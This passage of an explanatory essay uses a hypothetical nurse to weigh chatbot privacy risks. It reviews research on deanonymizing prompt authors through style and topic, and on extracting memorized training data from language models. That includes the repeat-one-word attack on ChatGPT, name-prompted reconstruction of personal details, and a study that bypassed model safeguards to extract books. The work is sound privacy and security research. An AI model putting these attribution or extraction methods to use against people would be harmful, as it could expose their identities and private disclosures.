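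The researchers also produced full dossiers on about 140 people at roughly $100 each, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The 89 volunteers who read their own dossiers rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

These searches started from a known person, which is much easier than starting from an unnamed text. But a stranger with a short list of people who could have written the nurse's message could search for each of them the same way. In the earlier example, a public register and some way of working out ages left him with 16 nurses in her town. At $100 each, dossiers on all of them would cost about $1,600, and he would only need one to mention Crohn's disease or a custody dispute. A blackmailer or a private investigator might pay that, though an idle reader wouldn't.

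The low rate from the real interviews is probably a better guide to the nurse's risk from a stranger than the high rate from the invented ones. If she lives in the city and nothing online connects her with her illness or her court case, a search will most likely end with no name or the wrong one. She is easier to identify in the small town, because a list of local nurses leaves the stranger with few candidates. A patient who has told a newspaper about a rare disease, or a litigant whose judgment is online under her own name, is much more like the people in the invented interviews. The nurse can't tell which group she belongs to by rereading her message, because the page that identifies her might be a fundraiser her sister set up.

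## Whether writing style and habits of topic give an author away

Even if nothing online connects the nurse's name with her illness or her court case, her words might still identify her to anyone who has something else she wrote. Her third premise, that the way she writes does not identify her, is false if that reader can tell that the same person wrote both texts.

### How authorship attribution works

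Most methods turn each text into numbers and look for the known author whose numbers are closest. The simplest numbers are counts of short character sequences.

Suppose the nurse's old account contains the message "cant sleep again, any tips??" and a new, nameless account sends "cant face court again, any advice??" A program lists every run of four characters in each message, including spaces and punctuation. It finds 25 runs in the old message and 32 in the new one, and 11 appear in both. Most of the 11 come from the phrase "again, any".

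Another user's account contains the message "How should I prepare for a court hearing?" It has 38 sequences and shares only four with the new message, all from the word "court" and the spaces around it. When no sequence repeats within a message, the usual score (*cosine similarity*) is the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two messages' sequence totals. The nurse's old message scores 11/√(25 × 32) = 0.39 and the other user's scores 4/√(32 × 38) = 0.11, so the program picks the nurse.

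Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning, might instead match the new message to the other user's, because both are about court, while the nurse's old message is about sleep. Character counts depend more on style and embeddings more on topic, but each reflects some of both.

Real systems compare many messages per person and give less weight to sequences that nearly everyone uses. With only one short message from each account, a single phrase can decide the result, even one that many people might type, such as "again, any".

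### From blogs to single passages

In the early 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used such counts to work out who wrote the disputed essays in the Federalist Papers, a set defending the US Constitution. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), Rao and Rohatgi first warned in 2000 that the method could threaten anonymous internet users. They took 68 people who had each posted at least 5,000 words, split each person's writing in half, and compared how often common words appeared. For 40 of the 68, the two halves were closer to each other than to anyone else's writing.

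Picking one person out of 68 is much easier than picking one out of everybody online. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) raised the number of candidates to 100,000. The researchers removed three posts from a blog, treated them as unsigned, and had a program work out which blog they came from. According to Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the program measured about 1,200 features of each post, such as the number of words that occurred only once. To exclude topic, the researchers counted only function words, such as "since" and "because". Each choice between two such words reveals very little about a person, but hundreds of these choices together form a profile.

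The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. When it answered only if its confidence was high, 80% of its answers were right, and it still correctly identified about 10% of the authors.

People who want to stay anonymous often write differently from how they write under their own names. To test this, the researchers took about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, and tried to use one blog to find the other. Their first guess was right about 12% of the time. The nurse's upset message about the assault may also not sound much like her request for help with a job application.

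Some language models can now identify an author without being given a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, without web access, and asked who wrote it. The model correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

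The Reddit users had each posted more than 500 times in the past year, and most people write far less. A model's reported familiarity with someone predicted whether it could recognise their writing.

The journalist Kelsey Piper found a similar limit when she tested Claude Opus 4.7, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model correctly attributed to her a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. But it couldn't identify friends who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members of the group instead, one of them Piper.

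One reader objected that the model may guess Piper too readily because she is known for asking chatbots to identify her writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a chatbot also identified its writer Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the model's training data.

A nurse who has published almost nothing is probably as hard for a model to recognise as Piper's friends were. Wrong answers are also a risk. People who spend time together pick up each other's phrases, so a model might name a colleague who posts more than she does.

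### Why chatbot messages are harder to match

Unless a model has already learned how the nurse writes, someone has to compare her messages with others they know to be hers. Chatbot conversations contain little material for this comparison. The table uses figures Pham and colleagues compiled for several collections. The last column multiplies the two before it, so it is only a rough guide.

| Collection | Median words per text | Average texts per person | Rough words per person |
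|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 45 | 7 | 300 |
| Coding conversations (SWE-Chat) | 58 | 27 | 1,600 |
| Reddit posts | 43 | 300 | 13,000 |
| Blog posts (the 2012 study) | 335 | 24 | 8,000 |

Reddit posts are as short as WildChat conversations, but a typical Reddit user in the collection has written hundreds of posts, while chatbot users have few conversations.

Longer texts tend to be easier to match to their authors. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested whether 47 language and embedding models, given a text, could place another by the same author among the five closest matches from about 21,800 candidates. The best model succeeded 26% of the time. The best result was 54% for texts of more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 19% for texts of ten tokens or fewer. The best result varied even more by type of text, with 84% for research papers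 and 12% for shopping reviews. Huang and colleagues caution that length, type and language overlap in their data, so some of these gaps may have other causes.

The same models did much better at deciding whether one person wrote two texts. The best one wrongly attributed 7.6% of pairs by different people to one author, and 7.6% of pairs by the same person to two. At that rate, a search through 21,800 candidates would produce about 1,650 false matches for every text, so a reader who already suspects one person has a far easier task than one who has to search all the candidates.

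Even a single prompt can be distinctive. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Half of the prompts were shorter than about 98 characters. A program trained on most of each user's prompts correctly identified who wrote the remaining ones 64% of the time.

Every prompt in this test came from an author the program had already seen, which a real attacker usually couldn't assume. In a separate test that also included prompts from strangers, a program that wrongly accepted only 1% of the strangers as known users recognised about 17% of the prompts from known users.

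Counts of words and two-word phrases alone reached 63% accuracy, almost as high as the full result. Ten measures of style, such as average word length and the share of punctuation, reached only 25%. A person's vocabulary, which Patel and colleagues treat as a kind of fingerprint, also depends on subject. Someone who asks about the same video game every day would be easy to match even if they wrote like everyone else.

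Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Chatbot Knows It's You*, tried to separate writing style from habits of topic by comparing conversations on different topics. They asked whether someone with the logs of a mental health chatbot, a legal chatbot and a medical chatbot could tell that the same person had used all three without logging in. They tested this on WildChat conversations of at least four turns. Given one pair of conversations by the same user on different topics and one pair by different users, their method scored the same-user pair higher 92% of the time.

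The chatbot's replies alone were enough for a score of 89%, because a chatbot partly adapts to its user's style and interests. Deleting the nurse's messages from a log and keeping the replies would therefore not make the log anonymous.

Some of this success may have come from the timing of messages, which the method also used. The benchmark gives heavy users extra weight because it includes every possible pair of a user's conversations. Someone with 4 conversations supplies 6 pairs, while someone with 40 supplies 780. The results may therefore overstate how well the method works on people who have written little.

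### Matching unnamed prompts to known accounts

PromptAnonBench, a benchmark that Pham and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most direct test of the nurse's premise when the chatbot provider is the one trying to identify the user. It concerns people who use a service that passes their prompts to the provider without their account or network address. The provider receives only the text, but it may also have old conversations from the same people's ordinary accounts, which it could search for the closest match.

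The researchers collected more than 175,000 conversations, keeping only what the users wrote. About 172,500 came from 25,357 WildChat users and 4,000 from 146 software developers using coding assistants, mainly Claude Code. Detected personal identifiers had already been removed from both collections, and the researchers also removed the developers' usernames, project names, file paths and links.

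They then sorted each collection by date and treated the last quarter of the conversations as unnamed, as though every user had switched to the anonymous service on the same day. The earlier conversations served as the company's records. In the simplest attack, a program used a Google model to turn each conversation into an embedding. For each unnamed conversation, it found the closest one in the records and attributed both to the same user if they were similar enough.

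Some of the unnamed users had earlier conversations in the records, while others were new. The *detection rate* is the share of returning users for whom the program linked at least one conversation to the right account. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of new users for whom it linked at least one conversation to someone else's account. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, a company that checked 1,000 new users would wrongly match about 100 of them.

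At that rate, the program detected 50% to 75% of about 30 returning developers, depending on the method and the records it used. Random guessing detected no more than 5%. Among the 500 to 1,500 returning WildChat users, it detected up to about 10%, compared with at most 1% for guessing.

Older records were less useful. When the researchers left a gap of a quarter or half of the collection between the records and the unnamed conversations, detection fell but stayed well above chance. In one case, the program linked two WildChat conversations held five months apart, from more than 40,000 candidates. Adding more records didn't reliably help, because it also added more people who could be mistaken for the author.

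When Pham and colleagues tried using language models to re-rank their matches, early results were no better than before, even though one might expect a language model to do better than a comparison of embeddings. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a knockout method for finding matches with a language model. The method splits tens of thousands of candidate texts into small groups and has the model pick the likeliest match in each group.

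A company with no records of a user could still try to sort unnamed conversations into groups by author. Suppose the nurse has four conversations, and a program puts three of them in a group with three by other people. For each of those three, precision is 3/6, because half the group is hers, and recall is 3/4, because the group has three of her four. The benchmark averages precision and recall over all conversations, then combines the two averages into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If every conversation had these values, the score would be 0.6.

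The clustering methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the developers' conversations and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Simple baselines, such as putting each conversation in its own group, scored 0.1 to 0.3. The groups are therefore far from accurate, but someone who obtained one could start to profile its main author.

### Why rewriting barely helped

Pham and colleagues also tested defenses against their own attack. One tool, StyleRemix, rewrote every prompt in a formal tone. Another, from the anonymous chat service OpenAnonymity, replaced identifying names with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitals. The researchers' own method left the prompts unchanged and added a final message to make the embedding model treat the conversation as one about a random subject, such as beekeeping.

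None of these methods reduced the detection rate by much. The decoy message disrupted the grouping of conversations the most, but a provider that knew about the trick could look for the message and ignore it. A much harsher method replaced words at random until the developers' conversations were unintelligible, and the program still detected 40% to 50% of the developers.

Part of the explanation is that the benchmark counts a user as detected if even one conversation is linked, so a defence has to disguise all of them. The tools also left the subject of each conversation intact. The nurse's questions would still be about Crohn's disease and night shifts if rewritten in formal English, and embeddings are good at detecting a shared subject.

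The results from *PromptPrint* support this explanation. When a model completely paraphrased each prompt, accuracy fell from 64% to 43%. About two thirds of the correct matches survived, so a good deal of what the program recognised was probably subject matter. Patel and colleagues conclude instead that a user's fingerprint lies in surface wording and "vanishes entirely" when someone rephrases the prompt, but accuracy after paraphrasing was still more than 400 times better than chance.

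Rewriting may be more useful against a method that uses only style. According to Narayanan's 2012 post, authors could apparently defeat that study's program by deliberately changing how they wrote. Relying on rewriting would be risky against a reader who can also compare topics.

### How to read these rates

The 10% rate in the WildChat result is a share of users, not the chance that a given message leads back to its author. If a program has a 1.5% chance of linking any one conversation to its author, and a user has seven conversations, it has about a 10% chance of linking at least one of them, and that one may be as harmless as a request for a recipe.

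The program missed most returning WildChat users, and many of its matches would be wrong. Even if only half of the unnamed users were new, it would falsely match about one new user for every returning user it detected. A company could use such results to decide which accounts to examine more closely, but they would be poor evidence of who wrote a particular message.

The 50% to 75% rate for developers is weak evidence about the nurse. The test had about 30 people, so each one changes the rate by roughly three percentage points. The developers also had nearly four times as many conversations each as the WildChat users, often about a continuing project, and two conversations about the same unusual software are easy to match, whoever wrote them.

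The WildChat rate could also be too low for someone like her. The benchmark recognised returning users by a scrambled network address and some browser settings, so it counted anyone who came back on a different connection as new. WildChat users had agreed to share their chats, so they may also have held back the continuing personal stories that make two conversations easy to connect. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the private medical and legal conversations of ordinary account holders.

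The evidence is clearer about topic than about style. The nurse's premise covers both, so it is false if her recurring subjects identify her, even if her sentences are completely ordinary. The distinction still affects what she should do, because changing her punctuation won't help if both sets of messages describe the same illness, job and custody dispute.

### A link to an account is not a name

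None of these chatbot studies recovered anyone's legal name. In WildChat, the "identity" was a scrambled network address, in some studies combined with browser settings. In the coding data, it was usually a username on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Reddit result from Desai and colleagues was also a username. A match shows that the same person probably wrote two sets of text, but it reveals their name only if one set is already linked to it.

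Suppose the nurse keeps her old account for questions about her illness and her work, and opens a second one for the assault and the custody case, with an email address that reveals nothing about her. If she uses the same phone and internet connection for both, OpenAI can link the accounts much more quickly through those than through her writing. If it had only the text of her conversations, and she was like the WildChat users, it would probably fail to link them.

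Researchers have had moderate success detecting people who use several accounts. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a study of Wikipedia comments in which Solorio and colleagues used 239 features of language to detect such users and were right 68% of the time.

The subjects of the nurse's second account may make it harder to match to her first. Wang and colleagues found that legal conversations were among the hardest to match, because different people write about legal problems in much the same way. Personal outpourings were also hard, because the same person can sound different from one mood to the next. Role-play and creative writing were the easiest to match. But the nurse would also have to keep the content of the two accounts separate, and a custody case may force her to explain how her illness affects her as a parent, which would give the accounts a topic in common.

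If OpenAI did connect her two accounts and the old one contained her job application, the company would have a name for everything in the new one. If she had kept the old account pseudonymous too, the company would know more about her but still not have her name. A single match would also expose more with a second account than with a service that sends each conversation separately, because all the conversations in the account share one login.

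A stranger with a leaked copy of the new account's chats can't search OpenAI's records, but could compare the chats with public writing, such as posts under a username in a patients' forum. A match wouldn't reveal the user's name, but years of posts might contain the biographical facts needed to identify her through a web search.

The other parent already has one person in mind and years of her text messages, so he only has to compare two sets of writing, which is easier than searching. The 7.6% error rate from *AuthBench* would be weak proof in court, and a comparison between text messages and chatbot prompts might be even less accurate. But he may not care about proof, and he could recognise the missing apostrophe in "cant" and the double question marks without any software. If she had a model rewrite her prompts in neutral English, those habits would disappear, but he would still recognise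 the custody hearing.

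## Whether a model trained on conversations can repeat them

The other parent has the nurse's text messages to compare with her chats, but he would still need to get the chats. He might be able to get them from the model itself. If OpenAI trained its next model on her conversation, millions of people would be using a model trained on her account of the assault. Her fourth premise is that none of them will get it to repeat her words along with anything that leads to her.

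### How a conversation becomes training data

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those choices, to make the training text more likely. Developers usually train a model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict every token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. *Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches it how to answer, using a smaller set of example conversations. *Reinforcement learning* makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. A provider could use customers' chats at any of these stages, unless those customers have opted out.

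In supervised fine-tuning, the model usually learns only to predict the reply. If x is everything the user wrote and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The sum leaves out the tokens of x, so this stage doesn't directly train the model to produce the nurse's message. But replies often repeat what the user said. If she asks for a letter to her lawyer, the reply is her story in the first person, and the model learns to predict that reply.

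In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned several models on data containing *canaries*, invented records with a known secret. In one task the model had to rewrite a rough email, and the correct reply always ended with a four-digit code. When the user's message also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the message, even after extensive repetition in training. If the code had appeared only in the replies during training, the model could learn to recall it reliably.

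This is mildly good news for the nurse, because a letter that restates what she just typed is mostly copied. It also suggests that careless clean-up could make things worse. If a company's software masked her town in her message but missed it in the reply, the model would have to learn the town to predict it.

A model may still weakly memorize details that appear only in the user's message. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, which didn't call for names. They then gave the model the text just before a person's name in a summary. It supplied the right name once, as often as before fine-tuning. When they also gave it the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after,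 but covered only 15 different names both times.

### When a text counts as memorized

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, gave a definition that later work builds on. A string s is *extractable* from a model if there is some prompt c after which s is the model's most likely continuation of its length. If s also appears in at most k training documents, it is *k-eidetic* memorized. The most worrying case would be k = 1, such as a sentence that only the nurse wrote, in one conversation.

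The definition doesn't specify who could find the prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore separated two cases in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. A text is *discoverably* memorized if the model produces it when given the words that preceded it in the training data. It is *extractably* memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. Someone who had the first half of the nurse's message could test whether the model produces the rest, but a stranger would have to construct a prompt without having seen the message.

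Neither definition rules out coincidence, because a model could write "my custody hearing is next month and I'm scared" without having seen the nurse's chat. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with 5,000 written after its training ended. Given the start of each passage, the model correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it couldn't have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text. When it had to complete 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and almost zero, respectively.

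Cooper and colleagues accordingly require that the model produce the text with a higher probability than it gives to comparable text from outside its training data, and that someone be able to get the text out in a realistic number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the nurse's paragraph, an attacker would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

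The difference between the two requirements is large. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that one Llama model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues ran the first large demonstration of memorization using GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 passages and looked for text that the model predicted suspiciously well. One method compared GPT-2's predictions with ordinary file compression. Repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress, so a passage that GPT-2 predicted well but that compressed badly was a good candidate for memorization.

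"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" used 18 combinations of methods to pick 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2 that might be memorized. The researchers confirmed, with help from OpenAI, that 604 contained memorized text. For the best combination, 67% of the passages it picked did. Of the 604, 46 named people in text that wasn't from the news, and 16 gave private people's contact details. One passage contained the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in a single training document.

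Three years later, Nasr and colleagues tried to extract training text from ChatGPT, whose training as a chat assistant seemed to prevent this. When they gave it short random snippets of text to repeat and continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to 50-token passages copied from the web. But when they asked it to repeat one word over and over, it eventually stopped and sometimes produced training text instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as the contact details in someone's email signature. The attack worked only on that model.

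These passages came from the web, not from users' chats. However, the researchers could only recognise text that was on the web, since they confirmed each passage by finding it in nine terabytes of public data. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150. Most of the other 344 were probably invented, but this method could not have identified a private conversation among them.

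### Repetition, size and rarity

A document that appears once in a training set can still contain the same string many times. Carlini and colleagues found a page that listed links to Reddit, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times, but none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none without extra hints. OpenAI had run through the training set about 12 times, so a link that appeared 33 times had passed through the model roughly 400 times.

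*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies of a text, and of the prompt's length. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much memorization as going from 100 to 1,000.

Unusual content is riskier because a model can't learn it from anyone else's conversations. A model can learn that nurses work shifts from thousands of conversations, but it can learn what happened on one nurse's ward only from hers. *TRAP* (2026) describes memorization as the part of a model's fit to its training records that the records don't share. It found more memorization when the training set was smaller, when nobody could derive a secret from the rest of the record, and when rare cases appeared among many easy ones.

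A conversation that a model processes only once is usually safer, because it makes one small change to the parameters and later training keeps changing them. But there is no safe number of repetitions. In the hospital study, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a code planted twice left a clear trace when other codes in the same data appeared up to 64 times, but no detectable trace when every code appeared only twice. Codes that appeared very late in training could also leave a stronger trace than codes repeated much more often earlier.

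If the nurse returns to the custody case every week for six months, the training data contains about 25 accounts of the same illness, job and dispute, in slightly different words. Researchers have mostly studied exact copies, so it is hard to say how much these retellings would increase the chance that a model repeats her story.

### Production models and later training stages

By 2025, researchers were trying to extract whole books from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10%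 or less.

This shows that safeguards on a commercial chatbot don't remove what the model has memorized. It is weak evidence that a model could repeat the nurse's conversation, which doesn't have thousands of copies and quotations online. The attackers also knew which text they wanted and how it began.

People who aren't trying to extract training text seem to get less of it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that ordinary sentences drew out far less training text than prompts copied from the training data. An empty prompt or a single common word often drew out as much as the copied prompts, but most of this was duplicated licences, code and templates.

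Fine-tuning data is closer to the nurse's case because it consists of conversations. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models wrote user questions, many of which closely resembled real examples from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that the usual test, which looks for matching wording, misses at least nine in ten of these cases. It missed one in which the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice answers.

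If a model repeated the nurse's story but made her 43, a search for exact copies would miss it, though her sister would still recognise it. Looser matching, however, can confuse two people with similar troubles. Barbero and colleagues tested their method only on open models because it depends on controlling the hidden markers around each message, which users of closed chatbots normally can't do.

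### Asking about a user by name

A more direct threat is that someone could type a user's name and ask the model for that user's other personal details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested this in the scenario of a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' medical or legal conversations.

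The researchers started with real questions from Reddit and gave each one to an invented person with a name, city, email address and date of birth. A language model then extended each question into a longer conversation, for example by having the user ask for an email to her doctor. Each invented person had two or three conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on these conversations. They used the version from the fifth pass through the data, so the model had processed each person's details roughly a dozen times.

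The attacker always knew the person's name and could see the probability the model gave to each possible token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. The attack explored many possible answers to prompts such as "The date of birth of [name] is" and produced a ranked list. It also lowered the rank of dates and cities that had a high probability in the model's output regardless of the name.

The table shows how often the right city was among the attacker's top 50 guesses for the medical data. The model could guess some cities before fine-tuning, so the last column is the best measure of what it learned from the conversations.

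| What the attacker had besides the name | Before fine-tuning | After | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 |
| Keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 7.6 |
| Age, sex and similar facts | 12.4% | 20.9% | 8.5 |
| Generic text in the format of the data | 7.6% | 22.3% | 14.7 |
| The real text with personal identifiers removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 |

When the attacker had only a name, the success rate for finding email addresses rose from 7.9% to 15.9%. For dates of birth, it rose from zero to only 0.2%. In the legal data, fine-tuning raised the rate for email addresses from 6.1% to 14.9%.

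These are links between a person and an identifying detail. Furukawa and Oprea used the symptoms only as a clue for finding the other details, and didn't try to recover anyone's illness or legal dispute from a name. An attacker who makes 50 guesses gets at least 49 wrong answers and needs some way to tell which guess, if any, is right. With five guesses, the attacker found 2.5% of the cities and 4.6% of the email addresses.

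Furukawa and Oprea's design probably made memorization easier than in many real chats. In the sample conversation they print, the reply includes a birth date, phone number and email address that the user never typed, and OpenAI's researchers found the strongest recall in that situation. Still, the effect wasn't limited to small open models. When Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations, the rate for email addresses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

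Larger models in the same family leaked more. When models were given a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate at which a model with three billion parameters leaked email addresses, but raised it by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion. *TRAP* reports no consistent effect of size when training stops at the point where the model best predicts conversations it hasn't seen. Furukawa and Oprea stopped at that point too, so it remains unclear how size changes the effect of fine-tuning on leakage.

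### What changes without the name

Suppose a small company offers a legal chatbot and fine-tunes it on a few thousand customers' conversations, including the nurse's. The risk that this chatbot repeats her story is much higher than it would be for a large general model trained on the same conversation, because her conversation is a larger share of the chatbot's fine-tuning data.

A future employer might type the nurse's name into the chatbot. If neither she nor the chatbot ever used her name, nothing in the training text connects it with the assault. Every attack in Furukawa and Oprea's study began with a name, and all of them would fail here except by a lucky guess. Leaving out her name therefore protects the nurse, provided that it wasn't in an uploaded court document or at the bottom of a letter the chatbot drafted.

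Even without her name, the other parent could describe a 41-year-old nurse with Crohn's disease and a custody hearing, and see whether the model adds an assault by a colleague. This could work in principle because any text that came before a memorized passage can help get the model to repeat it. But the table gives only weak support for this approach. Adding a person's real symptoms to the name helped the attacker less than adding generic text about a headache in the right format. Much of the gain therefore came from imitating the data rather than from knowing about the person. The study also didn't test details without a name.

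He would also have trouble interpreting the answer, because a model asked to continue a story about a nurse with troubles at work might well invent an assault. To check, he would have to run the comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend, using many similar nurses who weren't in the data. He might skip that and believe the answer.

A model can memorize a chat without holding a usable profile of the person who wrote it. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chat histories into the training data of several models. The models memorized the chats but could not assign meaningful likelihood to the description of the person who wrote them.

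Finally, a colleague could see part of the story by accident and might recognize the night shift and the argument in the medication room, even if the model had changed the nurse's age. The model would have to have memorized the passage and then produce it, without being asked for it, for one of the few people who know her. That seems very unlikely for any one user, but leaving out her name does nothing to prevent it.

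Models can also combine details from different people's lives. GPT-2 once wrote about a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. A model could likewise attach another nurse's name to this nurse's story.

### Iruda

The best-known case of a chatbot repeating private messages is Iruda, made by the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab. The company built it using conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, which people had submitted to Scatter Lab's apps for analysing their relationships. Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users within a month.

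In January 2021, Iruda began giving out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers, according to The Korea Times (2021). Users of one of the apps protested that their conversations seemed to have leaked, Choi reported at the time in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*.

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises what the country's privacy regulator found. Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It had also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda picked its replies. The company argued that users had agreed to "new service development" when they logged in to the apps. The regulator decided that nobody could have understood from this phrase that their messages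 would be used for a chatbot.

Scatter Lab posted a separate set of 1,431 messages with its models on GitHub after removing some details. The messages contained first names without surnames, and places without the district or neighbourhood, but they still showed people's sex and relationships. The regulator found that this broke the rule against including information that could identify someone in pseudonymized data. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the regulator found eight violations overall and imposed 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in penalties. In June 2025, a Seoul court ruled on a class action by users, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

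The Iruda case is limited evidence about memorization because the chatbot picked real messages from a database. It could repeat a message word for word even if the message appeared only once and the model had not memorized it. The case mainly shows the risk of a company letting a chatbot retrieve private messages. It also shows a benefit of leaving out names, because Iruda could not have given out a name that nobody had typed.

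The March 2023 bug that exposed some ChatGPT subscribers' details didn't involve memorization either. The Korean regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to report the leak properly, according to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*. Nasr and colleagues extracted web text from models, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted books. Neither study shows a major provider's model repeating its users' private chats, but outsiders would struggle to confirm such a leak because they can't see the training conversations.

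### What safeguards in training guarantee

Companies can filter personal details out of conversations before training, but the model still sees whatever the filter misses. Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool, on their data. It caught every email address but missed around 40% of locations, even when mislabeled locations counted as caught. It also wrongly masked many things as dates, such as doses of medicine. A model trained on the filtered medical data left placeholders in about a third of the replies that needed personal details. A filter of this kind would remove the nurse's name if she typed it, but not a description of an argument on a ward, because it has no category for that.

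*Deduplication* removes repeated copies of a text and can cut memorization by up to ten times, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023). The benefit varies, and there is no guarantee that a model won't memorize a particular text. Nasr and colleagues compared two pairs of open models and found that the versions trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more memorized text. Deduplication also doesn't protect a story that appears only once, and 25 retellings of a story may differ too much to be removed as copies.

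Deleting a conversation after training doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned from it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that information nobody can extract at first may only be hidden, and later training can change what people can recover.

*Differential privacy* is the only one of these safeguards with a mathematical guarantee. During training, it limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each update. For any outcome, such as an attack recovering the nurse's sentence, the guarantee is

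P(outcome with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection. Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8, with δ at one in 100,000. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her sentence from a model that has never seen it. With ε = 2, adding her record could raise that chance to at most about 17 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%.

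The method lowers the model's quality and takes more computing time. When Szep and colleagues tested it on the discharge summaries, the model produced over 60% fewer names from the data, a larger reduction than with any other method they tried, but training was unstable and the results varied from run to run. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that leading models such as GPT-3 didn't use it.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a separate record and the nurse has ten about the assault, the limit for all ten together uses ten times the ε. An ε of 2 becomes 20, and the formula no longer rules out anything. A company could treat all of one person's conversations as a single record, but it would then have to keep track of which conversations are hers.

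## What can be inferred and used without knowing who someone is

Even if no reader ever finds out who the nurse is and no model ever repeats her words, her argument still depends on its fifth premise, that a disclosure can't hurt her unless someone learns her identity.

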